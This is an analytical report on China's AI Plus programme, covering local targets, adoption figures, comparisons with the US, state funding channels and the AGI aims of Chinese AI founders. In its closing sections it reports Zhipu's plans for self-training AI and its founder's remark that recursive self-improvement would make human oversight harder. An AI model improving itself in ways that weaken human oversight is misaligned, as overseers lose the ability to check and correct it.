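The state also uses shared data to spread AI. Groups of central state firms in energy, transport, low-carbon development and finance have assembled more than 1,000 datasets. But when the government research institute CAICT assessed datasets at several central state firms for its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), it found missing details, repetition, formatting errors and material irrelevant to the task.

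Standards help firms combine models and machines from different suppliers. China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). That figure does not measure how many firms follow them.

Under AI Plus, schools are to teach pupils about AI and to use AI virtual teachers and "learning partners". The State Council wants AI education at every level, and wants teaching to move from passing on knowledge towards building abilities.

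### From Beijing to Chongqing

Chongqing, for example, responded to the central text with an action plan in December 2025 and a plan for the rest of the decade in July 2026.

| Subject | State Council, August 2025 | Chongqing, December 2025 | Chongqing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices and agents | Over 70% uptake by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Over 70% by 2026, over 80% by 2027 | Over 90% by 2030 |
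| Health care | AI for assisted diagnosis, health management and insurance | AI-assisted diagnosis at local clinics | 30 "future hospitals" |
| Education | Learning partners and virtual teachers | AI teaching assistants, with model schools and districts | 50 "future schools" |
| Data | High-quality datasets | Datasets for city government and local industries | 5,000 datasets, up from 85 in 2025 |
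| Employment | Assessment of risks to jobs | Monitoring of employment at key firms, and AI training for the unemployed | A platform to predict unemployment risks |

In health care, the State Council asked only for an orderly spread of AI into diagnosis, health management and insurance. Chongqing's first plan assigned the work to the city's health and development commissions and added traditional Chinese medicine. The 2026–2030 plan is much more detailed. It describes a health agent for residents, AI for medical images, surgery and prescriptions, and a pathology system that lets hospitals share diagnoses. It also sets a target of 30 future hospitals.

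A target like this makes it easy to see whether the city has done something, but it counts sites rather than how much they use AI. The plan doesn't define a future hospital, and one of its examples of AI in medicine is an assistant that directs patients to the right department, so a hospital might qualify with that alone. The city has set percentage targets before working out how to measure what they cover. It intends to build a statistical system for the intelligent economy, in line with national arrangements, and promises a mid-term and a final evaluation.

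Chongqing has more useful targets for computing power and AI companies, because both include a starting figure, so residents can check in 2030 whether the numbers have risen. The city aims to increase its computing power from 30,000 to 150,000 petaflops and its number of AI companies from 392 to 1,000.

### The programme in late 2026

On 11 September 2026 the industry ministry set out plans for the software industry. By 2028 it wants 20,000 software firms to be using AI coding tools and development platforms, and it wants 100 exemplary applications of agents in key industries. Only firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan count towards the 20,000, according to *中国日均词元调用量破500万亿 应用将覆盖2万企业* in Singapore's 联合早报. The ministry also plans app stores for agents and libraries of "skills", ready-made packages that teach an agent a particular kind of work. According to National Business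 Daily, a ministry official said AI was changing software faster than anything before it.

AI Plus gained political weight in October. The State Council alone had issued the original AI Plus opinions, but on 9 October the party's Central Committee joined it in issuing opinions on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on technology, which call for the full implementation of AI Plus. A week later Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that heard a report on the programme's progress. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) reports that the meeting called AI "a key factor shaping future development" and asked for closer matching of supply and demand and more pilot testing. The published summary contains no adoption figures.

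The meeting also said practical applications should drive technological innovation. Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, told National Business Daily that China should put application first and avoid a contest over pure theory and model size. In his account, factories would supply data to improve the technology, which would then find more uses. This resembles the cycle that Hannas and Chang describe, but Pan's examples are quality inspection, maintenance and cars, and he mentions no path to general intelligence. The cabinet also supports frontier research. At an earlier meeting, in June, it called for faster construction of very large computing clusters and for support for companies' "frontier exploration", according to 經濟通.

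On 3 November the NDRC set out its next steps. It will start with individual tasks that are dangerous, dirty or tedious, such as mining, work at heights and disaster relief. It will also continue to build pilot bases for whole industries and write guidance on where AI is suitable.

### How far AI has spread

At the November briefing the NDRC said that China has more than 56,000 smart factories, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警，做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障*. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports from the same briefing that there are more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories, and says these widely use AI to inspect products, monitor production and find faults. The larger total presumably includes less advanced plants, some of which may be automated without using much AI.

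CAICT is less upbeat than the NDRC, and in January 2026 it still described adoption as "hard" and "shallow". In its figures, production's share of the known uses of large models in industry rose from 18.8% to 25.9% in a year. This is not the share of factories that use the models. Management and operations had the largest share of uses, so much of what counts as industrial AI happens in offices.

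CAICT picked its individual cases because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence about the typical firm. In one, a steel mill's model predicted the width of hot-rolled steel to within two millimetres 83% of the time. In another, a system that sorts work orders and answers questions about company data saved employees at the property company China Jinmao half an hour a day. CAICT also found that humanoid robots, the most visible symbol of the programme, were mostly used in teaching, research, shows and reception areas at the end of 2025.

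Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that the models are not the main obstacle to using AI in manufacturing. Factories need very reliable systems and good data, production lines differ from one another, and costs are high. If Yang is right, a better frontier model would not by itself speed up adoption much.

By June 2026 Chinese models were handling more than 500 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 350,000 for every person in the country. That is far more than people could read, so software must be producing most of this text for other software or for its own reasoning. The total measures how much text the models process, not how many people benefit, and it rises when agents use more tokens than a task needs.

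### Is China ahead of the United States?

The evidence that China leads in putting AI to use is weaker than the agreement on this point suggests. Schmidt and Xu, Hannas and Chang, and Chinese state television all say or accept that it does.

According to CAICT, Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, handled 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, and Google handled 42 trillion. CAICT concludes that leading Chinese cloud companies are in the world's top tier, but Google was ahead, and figures for two companies don't show how the two countries compare. China's national total of 500 trillion isn't comparable with Google's 42 trillion, because it dates from eight months later and covers every provider.

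Even within China, token counts differ in what they include. CAICT expected public cloud services to process 2,000 trillion tokens for outside customers in all of 2025, which is four days' worth at the June 2026 rate. Use grew very fast, but the 2025 figure also excludes tokens that companies like ByteDance process for their own apps.

Other common measures favour one country or the other because of what they count:

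- **Users:** A raw count favours China, which has about four times as many people. It also treats someone who tries a chatbot once a month like someone who works with one all day.
- **Firm surveys:** Results depend on whether the question is about any use of AI or about regular use in production, and on whether small firms are included. The NDRC's 80% covers only "key industries", so a survey of all American firms would be a poor match for it.
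- **Usage data from AI companies:** American companies' records miss most people in China, who mainly use Chinese services.
- **Industrial robots:** China leads by a wide margin. But many of these machines repeat fixed movements and contain little AI, so the lead is mostly evidence of strength in automation.
- **Robotaxis:** Both countries have commercial services. They show how well one application works in the cities that allow it.
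- **Cloud computing:** American firms make more use of it. This matters because the cloud is the easiest way for a business to use a large model without buying its own chips.

American AI companies also receive more investment than Chinese ones. CAICT counted $38.1 billion of investment in American AI companies in the first half of 2025 and $3.67 billion in Chinese ones. Investment doesn't measure how many customers use AI products, but the companies that fit AI into other firms' work need funding.

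The claim of a Chinese lead is most convincing for factories and other physical settings, and least convincing for office work and business software. Specialists also disagree about China's record of spreading technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Sheehan thinks China has been very good at spreading technology for about 20 years, but doubts that AI Plus will repeat the success.

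### Sheehan's two cases

Sheehan's pessimistic case starts with a shortage of money. Local governments used to spend when Beijing called on them to, but they now earn much less from land sales. He cites Rhodium Group figures that show government revenue falling from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investors used to follow the government's lead, but the hostile policies of 2018 to 2023 left many of them wary. Chinese AI companies raised about $25 billion in 2021 and only $8.6 billion in 2024.

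AI is also harder to adopt than the technology of the 2015 Internet Plus campaign. A restaurant could join a delivery app in an afternoon, whereas a manufacturer may have to reorganise production around AI, which requires skilled staff or help from specialised start-ups. State-owned firms, which the party can mobilise most easily, are not known for technical talent or speed.

In the optimistic case, the shortage of money matters less because the richest places, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, also have the AI companies and hardware makers. These places can work out the problems, and private firms can then copy what is profitable. No country has more factories to try out robots in. Investment might recover once companies believe that the government supports them.

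Sheehan also thinks the policy could let officials experiment with less fear of punishment if a project fails. Some useful measures cost almost nothing. Courts might take the State Council's support for copyright rules "adapted to AI development" as a hint to let companies train on more copyrighted work, and publicly funded research could become training data. Sheehan thinks AI for science might turn out to be the most important part of the programme, but he doesn't know whether officials can remove whatever is holding it back.

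He leans towards the pessimistic case. He argues that policies like AI Plus have most of their effect in the first two years, and that this one came at a bad time. If AI does spread quickly, he would credit an economic recovery, cheaper and easier technology, or the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs.

Events since then have somewhat supported the optimists. The Hong Kong listings of early 2026 suggest that some investors are returning, and AI use has risen sharply. Agents have also become much more capable, which should make AI easier to install. But Sheehan had said that better technology might spread AI without the policy's help, so rapid adoption alone would not prove him wrong. A better test would be whether similar firms adopted AI faster where the local government pushed harder.

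### Box-ticking, waste and weak demand

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS points out that the targets steer the efforts of officials and firms, so reaching them may not mean much. She would rather measure output per worker in each industry than count robots. By that standard, the figures for smart factories, model uses and datasets measure activity rather than productivity gains, and China could reach all of them without a lasting rise in productivity.

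Local competition can also produce waste. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment warns of "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that everybody loses. If dozens of cities build the same robot industry, most of them will fail. Sheehan is less worried about waste in itself. He considers many projects that followed the 2017 plan wasteful, but believes the campaign still sped up the industry. The central government is trying to limit local subsidies. Xinhua reported that in March 2026 the State Council studied a list of cases in which local governments may not grant them.

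Demand for AI software is harder to judge. China's software and IT services industry had revenue of 15.48 trillion yuan in 2025, but that total includes a great deal of service work. Arcesati notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. Low prices help customers to try AI but leave developers with less money to adapt it for each customer. The industry ministry said in September that AI and software still needed to be integrated more deeply and more widely.

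### Jobs

In Singer's more troubling scenario, AI Plus succeeds, but each gain in growth could bring more social disruption. He thinks graduates are especially exposed, because a field may change completely while a student is at university. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan have already protested against Baidu's robotaxis.

Lü Weifeng of the China Software Industry Association expects that AI will take over much basic and repetitive coding and that some traditional jobs will shrink, according to 經濟通's *AI取代程序員？*. He also says firms are short of people who understand the technology, the business and the AI tools. Job losses and shortages can occur together because programmers who lose routine jobs may not have the skills for the new ones.

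The government's attention to AI's effect on employment has grown quickly. In August 2025 the State Council called for assessments of employment risk, in what Sheehan considered the highest-level document he had seen to address unemployment from AI. Legal Daily reported that the software plan of September 2026 includes a section on "employment-friendly" development. On 23 October the State Council's general office issued separate opinions on employment and AI, intended to open up new areas of work and develop new occupations faster, according to 联合早报's *中国国家发改委：密切关注AI对就业影响*.

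At the NDRC briefing on 3 November, the official Wang Ruomeng promised closer monitoring and early warning of job losses. The government would also adapt social insurance to changing forms of work and provide a basic safety net. Wang did not say how many jobs were at risk or how much the safety net would cost, and none of the measures would slow AI adoption.

The NDRC prefers to use AI for dangerous and unpleasant tasks, which should reduce conflict because few people want to keep the worst jobs in a mine. This doesn't help programmers, whose industry has its own adoption target. Wang also said that the government was adding new occupations, such as model trainer and data labeller, to the national list. Data labelling may not offer secure work, however, because CAICT reports that it is increasingly automated.

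## How much the state spends, and on what

The State Council gave AI Plus no budget of its own, and the Chinese government publishes no total for its spending on AI. Anyone who wants a total has to assemble it from fund registrations, bank announcements, calls for research proposals and press reports. These sources describe different kinds of money, including grants, which the state does not get back, investments by state funds in shares that may later be worth a great deal or nothing, and loans, which banks expect borrowers to repay with interest. A headline figure may also be the amount announced, the amount investors have committed to a fund, or the amount companies have received.

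### The channels

The state funds AI most directly through its research budget. Ministries and the National Natural Science Foundation invite proposals and give grants to the winners. *Ngor Luong Testimony* (Luong, 2024), a statement to a US congressional commission, describes the AI "megaproject" of 2018, which paid for work at universities, companies and research laboratories. State key laboratories, such as the one BIGAI runs with Peking University, also get steady government funding. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of up to $10 billion for all public spending on AI research in 2018.

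Larger sums go through government guidance funds, state-backed investment funds meant to draw private money into priority industries. A government agency sets up a partnership and contributes tax revenue or the proceeds of land sales. State-owned firms and banks also contribute. The agency can veto investments, and local funds often have to invest in their own area. A fund may buy shares in companies directly or invest in other funds, whose managers choose the companies. According to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, investors have committed 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) to guidance funds for all industries over two decades.

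These funds matter more now that other investors have withdrawn. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024) reports that government-led funds supplied 41% of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2023, up from 30% in 2020. With state-owned firms included, the share was 78%. Foreign money has largely gone. According to Wang, the share of Chinese venture capital raised by dollar-denominated funds fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

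The chip fund, officially the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, works the same way on a larger scale. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. The early money went to companies such as SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and to firms that make chipmaking equipment. The three rounds total about 687 billion yuan, more than 11 times the size of the national AI fund that two ministries set up in January 2025.

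Bank lending involves the largest sums and is the least specific to AI. Regulators press banks to lend to small and medium-sized technology firms, which owed them 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. A year later they owed 3.63 trillion, as Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina collection. These figures are for total outstanding debt, which grew by only about 360 billion yuan in 2025, and they cover technology firms of every kind. Rhodium Group finds that banks prefer to lend to large, established companies, which they consider safer.

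Local governments also provide grants, cheap premises and computing power. Shenzhen has a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics. At a technology park outside Beijing that Xi visited in February 2026, the city gives companies free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised a New York Times report of September 2026. Other cities, including Chongqing, give out vouchers for computing power.

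Enikos also mentions tax relief for a Shenzhen company that makes robotic exoskeletons. Tax breaks are hard to count because the state never collects the money, so they don't appear as spending.

Finally, the state buys AI, and Beraja and colleagues put these purchases at $5.6 billion a year. The government gets a product for its money, so this is not a subsidy in the usual sense, but a young company may value a reliable customer more than a grant. The same researchers had earlier found that police purchases of facial recognition software led the firms that sold it to innovate more. The new Five-Year Plan also supports government purchases of computing services.

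| Money | Date or period | Amount | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI megaproject | From 2018 | About $300 million | Research grants | Spread over dozens of projects |
| Guidance funds' investment in AI firms | 2000–2023 | $184 billion | Equity | Invested, by economists' estimate |
| Third round of the chip fund | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Equity | Committed |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Equity | Committed, partly invested |
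| Bank of China programme | 2025, over five years | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) | Loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing | Announced |
| National venture capital fund | Late 2025 | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Equity | Committed, partly invested |
| National data-centre plan | June 2026, over five years | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Mostly government debt | Press report, unconfirmed |

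The last item, a nationwide network of linked computing centres, would be the biggest commitment by far. *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan for it. State-owned firms such as China Mobile would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of technology such as AI chips. Beijing would pay mainly with government bonds, including very long-term ones, and state investment funds. With investment in the power grid included, the total could reach 5 trillion yuan. The agencies had not confirmed the plan, and talks were at an early stage.

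If the plan goes ahead, most of the new state money will go into computing. This fits the finding in MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that earlier support was heaviest for semiconductors. Such spending is compatible with either reading of Beijing's intentions. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that economic or military worries would be reason enough for the chip fund.

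### Where the $184 billion comes from

The best-known figure for Chinese state investment in AI, which the New York Times report used, is more than $184 billion from state-guided funds between 2000 and 2023. Beraja and colleagues calculated it by compiling a list of 1,863 government funds and using China's company registry to see what each one owned. If a fund had invested in another fund, they traced that fund's investments too, through as many as four layers, until they reached a company that sold goods or services. They could trace more than 90% of the money this way. The $184 billion went to 9,623 AI firms, an average of about $19 million each.

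Their very broad definition of an AI firm covers any company whose registered description contains one of a list of keywords, which includes "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning". About 1.4 million Chinese companies meet it. The industry ministry counts just over 6,600 AI companies, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), which is fewer than the number of "AI firms" that state funds have invested in. Some of those firms have since closed, but a good part of the $184 billion probably went to companies that few people would say work on AI.

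Narrower counts of investment support this. Beraja and colleagues find that government investment in AI firms grew steadily from 2015. If nearly all of the $184 billion was invested after that, state funds put in around $20 billion a year. The OECD counts only $13.9 billion of venture capital invested in Chinese AI firms in 2025, from state and private investors combined. Venture capital had slumped by then, which may explain some of the difference, but the keywords probably explain more.

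The $184 billion figure, then, probably overstates the money that went to AI companies, but it understates total state support for AI because it leaves out grants, loans, cheap computing and everything since 2023. It is also a poor guide to spending on AGI, since it treats a maker of warehouse robots the same as a company that trains frontier models. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, SCCEI's summary of the study, states that the money went to 1.4 million AI-related firms, but fewer than 10,000 of them received any.

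### Promises, payments and double counting

A fund's advertised size is usually the amount its partners have agreed to contribute, and they may have years to do so. In September 2026 the AI company Zhipu and an investment firm set up a fund in Hangzhou with 1 billion yuan of subscribed capital, 60% of it from two local state-backed investors. The partners have until September 2031 to pay, according to a press release from another partner, QuantGroup (2026), so the fund could hold little money for almost five years.

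The national AI fund has started investing, but the amount is not publicly known. At a press conference on 19 October 2026, an industry ministry official said the fund had backed a batch of good projects but, as the Chinese investment newsletter 战投观察 pointed out, named neither the companies nor the sums. Twenty-one months after the government created the fund, its $8.2 billion is still only the amount it may spend. Academic data also leave it unclear how much the state has invested. Beraja and colleagues describe $912 billion in one place as the amount government funds invested and in another as the funds' total capital, which may differ.

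Double counting arises because funds invest in other funds. Suppose a national fund puts 10 billion yuan into a provincial fund, which passes all of it to a city fund. The city fund then spends it on shares in a robot maker. Adding up the sizes of the three funds gives 30 billion yuan, but the robot maker has received only 10 billion. In Beraja and colleagues' data, 73% of the money that government funds invested went through at least one other fund first, so the error could be large. They avoid double counting by counting the money only when it reaches a company.

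The national venture capital fund of 2025, for example, has 100 billion yuan and works through three regional funds with registered capital of roughly 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each, according to Wang. Adding the regional funds to the national one would count the central government's contribution twice, but leaving them out would miss whatever other investors have put into them.

The same money can also be counted twice when it moves between channels. If a state bank invests in a guidance fund, both the bank and the fund may report the investment as support for AI. A city that builds a data centre and then gives companies vouchers to use it may count both the building and the vouchers. The 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan of 2026 would draw partly on bank loans and state investment funds. When Bank of China announced its programme in January 2025, its chairman named computing centres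 in the government's designated hubs as a priority, so some of the programme's loans could also be part of the data-centre plan.

### A trillion yuan and $650 billion

The Bank of China programme is often set against American spending. Spread evenly over five years, 1 trillion yuan is 200 billion yuan a year. At the exchange rate of early 2025, that is about $28 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. So:

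1,000 billion yuan ÷ 5 = 200 billion yuan ≈ $28 billion a year

$650 billion ÷ $28 billion ≈ 23

On this reckoning, four American companies planned to spend 23 times as much in a year as one of China's largest state banks.

The comparison makes China look weaker than it is, because it leaves out most Chinese money: the chip fund, the guidance funds, local governments, other banks and companies' own spending. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that 13 Chinese companies are on course to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion in the United States. The 13 include three state-owned telecoms companies, whose investment is neither government spending nor entirely private. According to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026), a research team linked to the think tank China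 Finance 40 Forum estimates total Chinese AI spending in 2026, including the cost of training and running models, at $220 billion, about a quarter of the American total. The team also found that big Chinese technology companies invest only about an eighth as much as their American counterparts.

Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026) cites Bloomberg as saying that Chinese data centres generally cost less to build because labour, parts and construction are cheaper and the state provides subsidies.

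In other respects, the comparison overstates China's spending. The American companies are spending their own and their investors' money, mostly on data centres and chips. By contrast, much of Bank of China's money will be lent only if companies want it and the bank thinks they can repay, and the bank might have made some of the loans without the programme. Only part of the $28 billion would go into computing, since the programme also covers fields such as robotics. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that state banks avoid risk and would rather finance mature technology than speculative research.

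A dollar also doesn't buy the same computing power in China as elsewhere. Reuters reported in 2025 on guidance that allows only Chinese AI chips in new data centres with any state funding, according to The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026). In June 2025 RAND judged that the main Chinese alternatives lagged behind Nvidia's chips in performance and production volume. The lower cost of buildings in China may not make up for these disadvantages.

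The $28 billion is credit from a state bank and the $650 billion is private investment, so their ratio does not measure either government's effort. Rhodium Group's comparison of infrastructure spending is a better measure of the resources available to AI in each country. It shows China spending about 17% as much as the United States.

### How much is for AGI

Very little public spending is both labelled as AGI and known in amount. The usual starting point is the 2018 megaproject, at about $300 million, but it funded AI research in general, so counting all of it probably overstates spending on AGI.

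The industry ministry's call for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors used the term 通用人工智能. At $30,000 per processor, roughly the price of a leading Nvidia training chip at the time, the chips for one such centre would cost about $31 million. Buildings, networks and electricity would add to this, and Chinese chips would be priced differently, but a handful of these projects would still cost only a few hundred million dollars.

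Spending on city programmes is harder to estimate. They relied largely on pooling existing computing capacity, so the new cost to the government could range from a small discount on computing to its full price. The largest gap in the spending figures is the state's AGI institutes, since even BIGAI's brochure gives no budget.

The known amounts add up to hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Spending by the institutes could raise that total considerably, but it would still be small compared with spending by the four American companies. If, for illustration, ten of the institutes each spent $100 million a year, together they would spend $1 billion a year. The four companies planned to spend that much every 14 hours in 2026.

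A small total is evidence against a crash programme to build AGI with very large models, which would need enormous data centres. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Beijing is funding other routes to AGI. A team working on brain-inspired learning rules needs salaries and some computing time, and Zhu's slogan of "small data, big tasks" implies that AGI will be cheap to train. Hannas and Chang could therefore accept the estimate and still maintain that the state is serious about AGI.

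There is no published total, partly because of secrecy and partly because AGI spending is hard to separate from other AI spending. Officials use 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") for large models as well as for human-level AI, so an analyst has to decide which projects to count. Central ministries, cities and universities also jointly fund the same institutes. A computing centre may train a general model at night and run a service that answers patients' questions during the day, and its electricity bill isn't split between the two uses. State investment in companies is also hard to classify. When a state fund buys shares in a company whose founder wants to build AGI, the purchase isn't labelled as AGI spending, though it may contribute more to AGI than a grant labelled that way.

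State funds had invested in Zhipu by March 2025 and may since have invested in DeepSeek, the Chinese company best known for pursuing AGI. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), citing Fortune, reported in May that the chip fund had invested in DeepSeek. But in June, The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026) reported that a different fund, the national AI fund, was still finalising talks to join the company's first round of outside funding. A single investment of this kind could be larger than the whole megaproject.

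Even so, the money has not been enough for DeepSeek to match its competitors. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes its founder as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." A founder who needs investors has a reason to overstate a shortage of money, but a government in an all-out race to AGI would be unlikely to leave its most famous laboratory short of it. In September 2026, Rhodium Group expected that even more aggressive state investment would probably go to chips rather than frontier laboratories.

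### Waste

Local officials, whose interests differ from Beijing's, choose many of the investments. They want companies in their own city and results while they are still in office. Guidance funds nominally have 15 to 20 years to wait for a return, but Wang finds that their real horizons are usually much shorter, partly because national managers delegate decisions to regional governments and private investors. Such short horizons are a poor match for AGI research, which may produce nothing to sell for a decade.

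Some Chinese investors compare the AI market to a children's game in which players pass a flower around until the music stops, because each investor hopes to sell an overvalued company to the next before the boom ends. Around 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in two years. Wang still thinks these are signs of industrial policy as well as a bubble, because Beijing financed solar panels and electric cars in a similar way and ended up with strong industries. The precedent is encouraging for robots and AI devices, which factories can make more cheaply as they make more of them. It applies less clearly to AGI, because extra companies don't lower the cost of a scientific advance.

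Waste in computing is better documented, though still in dispute. RAND criticises the inefficient allocation of AI chips among companies. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer cites a state think tank's figures for cloud use, about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. State firms and government agencies have tended to buy their own servers, so scarce chips are scattered across small facilities that run them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

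In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) dispute the many reports that describe Chinese data centres as largely empty, calling this a lazy assumption. They mapped more than 1,000 facilities and estimate China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. They note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so any vacancy rate depends heavily on which total is used. They sell this data, so they have an interest in showing that earlier figures were wrong, but a count of individual buildings is still a better basis for an estimate than a national guess. The surge in AI use during 2026 has probably filled some of the facilities that stood idle in 2024.

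### Does state money help companies?

The best evidence comes from the same study as the $184 billion figure. Beraja and colleagues compared AI firms backed by government funds with those backed by private funds, measuring performance by the number of software products each firm had produced. Government funds chose weaker firms. At the time of investment, the average privately backed firm had produced three times as much software as the average government-backed firm. By the end of 2023, however, the government-backed firms had increased their output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed firms.

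State-backed firms' software output grew faster partly because they started with fewer products. For example, a state-backed firm that went from two products to 12 would have grown by 500%, while a privately backed firm that went from six to 24 would have grown by only 300%, despite adding more products. Privately backed firms did produce more software in total. Counting products also gives a minor tool the same weight as a frontier model.

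The result still counts against the view that state funds mostly reward friends of officials, since firms chosen for their connections would not be expected to outgrow the rest. But it does not prove that the money caused the growth, because fund managers may have picked promising firms that would have done well anyway. In the study, firms backed by a fund from their own city did better than firms backed from elsewhere, though the two groups had looked much the same beforehand. This hints that managers were picking promising firms, since local managers may know things about a company that its software record does not show.

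State money may also attract private money. Among firms established after 2010 that received both, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. This could simply mean that state funds accept younger companies. But private investors followed much more often when a government fund had picked a company directly than when its money had arrived through another fund. The cash was the same in both cases, so investors seem to have responded to the government's choice, perhaps as a sign of quality or of official help with contracts and permits. The effect was stronger for firms with little software to show, where investors had less other evidence to judge by.

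Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed to establish that the returns justify the investment, or that guidance funds work better than China's other industrial policies. Their data end in 2023, before the national AI fund existed, and mostly cover years before 2021, when private venture capital began to collapse, according to Rhodium Group. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions to venture funds, according to Wang. With fewer private investors left to draw in, government funds may have a smaller effect now than in most of the years the study covers.

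## What Chinese AI companies are aiming at, and what chips allow

The founders of several leading Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and in 2026 some of them said that AI itself would do much of the work. Their biggest constraint is a shortage of computing power. US export controls and Beijing's own limits on imported chips each cause part of the shortage. Beijing's chip policy is therefore some of the best evidence of how much it wants AGI.

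### What the founders say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He repeated this in 2026, when DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. In at least one meeting, he promised investors that he would keep developing open-source models while pursuing AGI, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

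An unofficial transcript of an investor meeting, which neither DeepSeek nor Bloomberg has confirmed, gives a more detailed account of his views. In the extracts in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says that each model should first of all be useful to DeepSeek, so that the company can build the next one faster. He calls this the fastest route to AGI. He says the main thing missing is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, and that nobody in the world has found a method that works. He expects AGI to arrive gradually but sees no ceiling to the scaling of language models. Many Chinese researchers, by contrast, doubt that today's methods can lead to AGI.

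Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, has made similar statements and committed money to them. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, told staff that a "Touch High" plan would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). One of the plan's four priorities is "fully self-training" AI, which The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* explains as models creating new knowledge by interacting with each other. In September Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and the self-training system. By November Tang was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, as a critical path to AGI. He also warned that it would make human oversight harder (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI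 advances towards AGI*).

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), makes the boldest forecast, that AI will surpass AGI and become a superintelligence that can improve itself. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it would profit if customers believed him. But in September 2026 it announced plans for models far larger than most current ones, with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

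Yang Zhilin says he named his company Moonshot after the mission of reaching AGI. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, believes AGI must handle images and sound as well as text, though Qian notes that other Chinese companies see MiniMax as purely commercial.

It is less clear whether Tencent is aiming at AGI. Yao Shunyu, its chief AI scientist, spoke at the January AGI conference that Zhipu co-hosted at Tsinghua, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Tencent has also invested heavily in world models, which predict how surroundings will change, and put 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek. All of this could be ordinary business for a company that expects AI to be valuable.

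The companies may also mean something less dramatic by AGI than Wu's forecast suggests. At a Shanghai AI conference in July, the Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese laboratories took AGI to mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several. AI that could do most human work would still change the economy enormously.

### Two ways for AI to improve itself

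The American version of AI self-improvement happens mostly in software. An AI writes code for an experiment, runs it, studies the result and helps to train its successor. Each cycle can be short because all of it can happen inside the data centre, and the main limit is computing power.

In the loop that Zhipu's Zhang Peng describes, which Qian calls the "embodied closed loop", a robot's experience feeds back into its model. Before the robot acts, the model has to take in images and sound as well as language, and use a world model to predict what an action will do. This loop is slower than the software one, but a country with many factories can run large numbers of robots at once.

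The companies have started to build parts of this loop. Alibaba has released a robot model, RynnBrain, and Ant Group has released an open one that it describes as a step towards AGI. ByteDance calls world models one path to AGI. But much of what the leading developers did in 2026 looks more like the software version. MiniMax said in February that AI was generating 80% of its new code, and Zhipu treats coding agents as central. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, leaked minutes of Liang's meeting show him dismissing world models as "irrelevant" to higher intelligence. He expects self-improving AI to solve robotics later, which reverses the order in the embodied loop.

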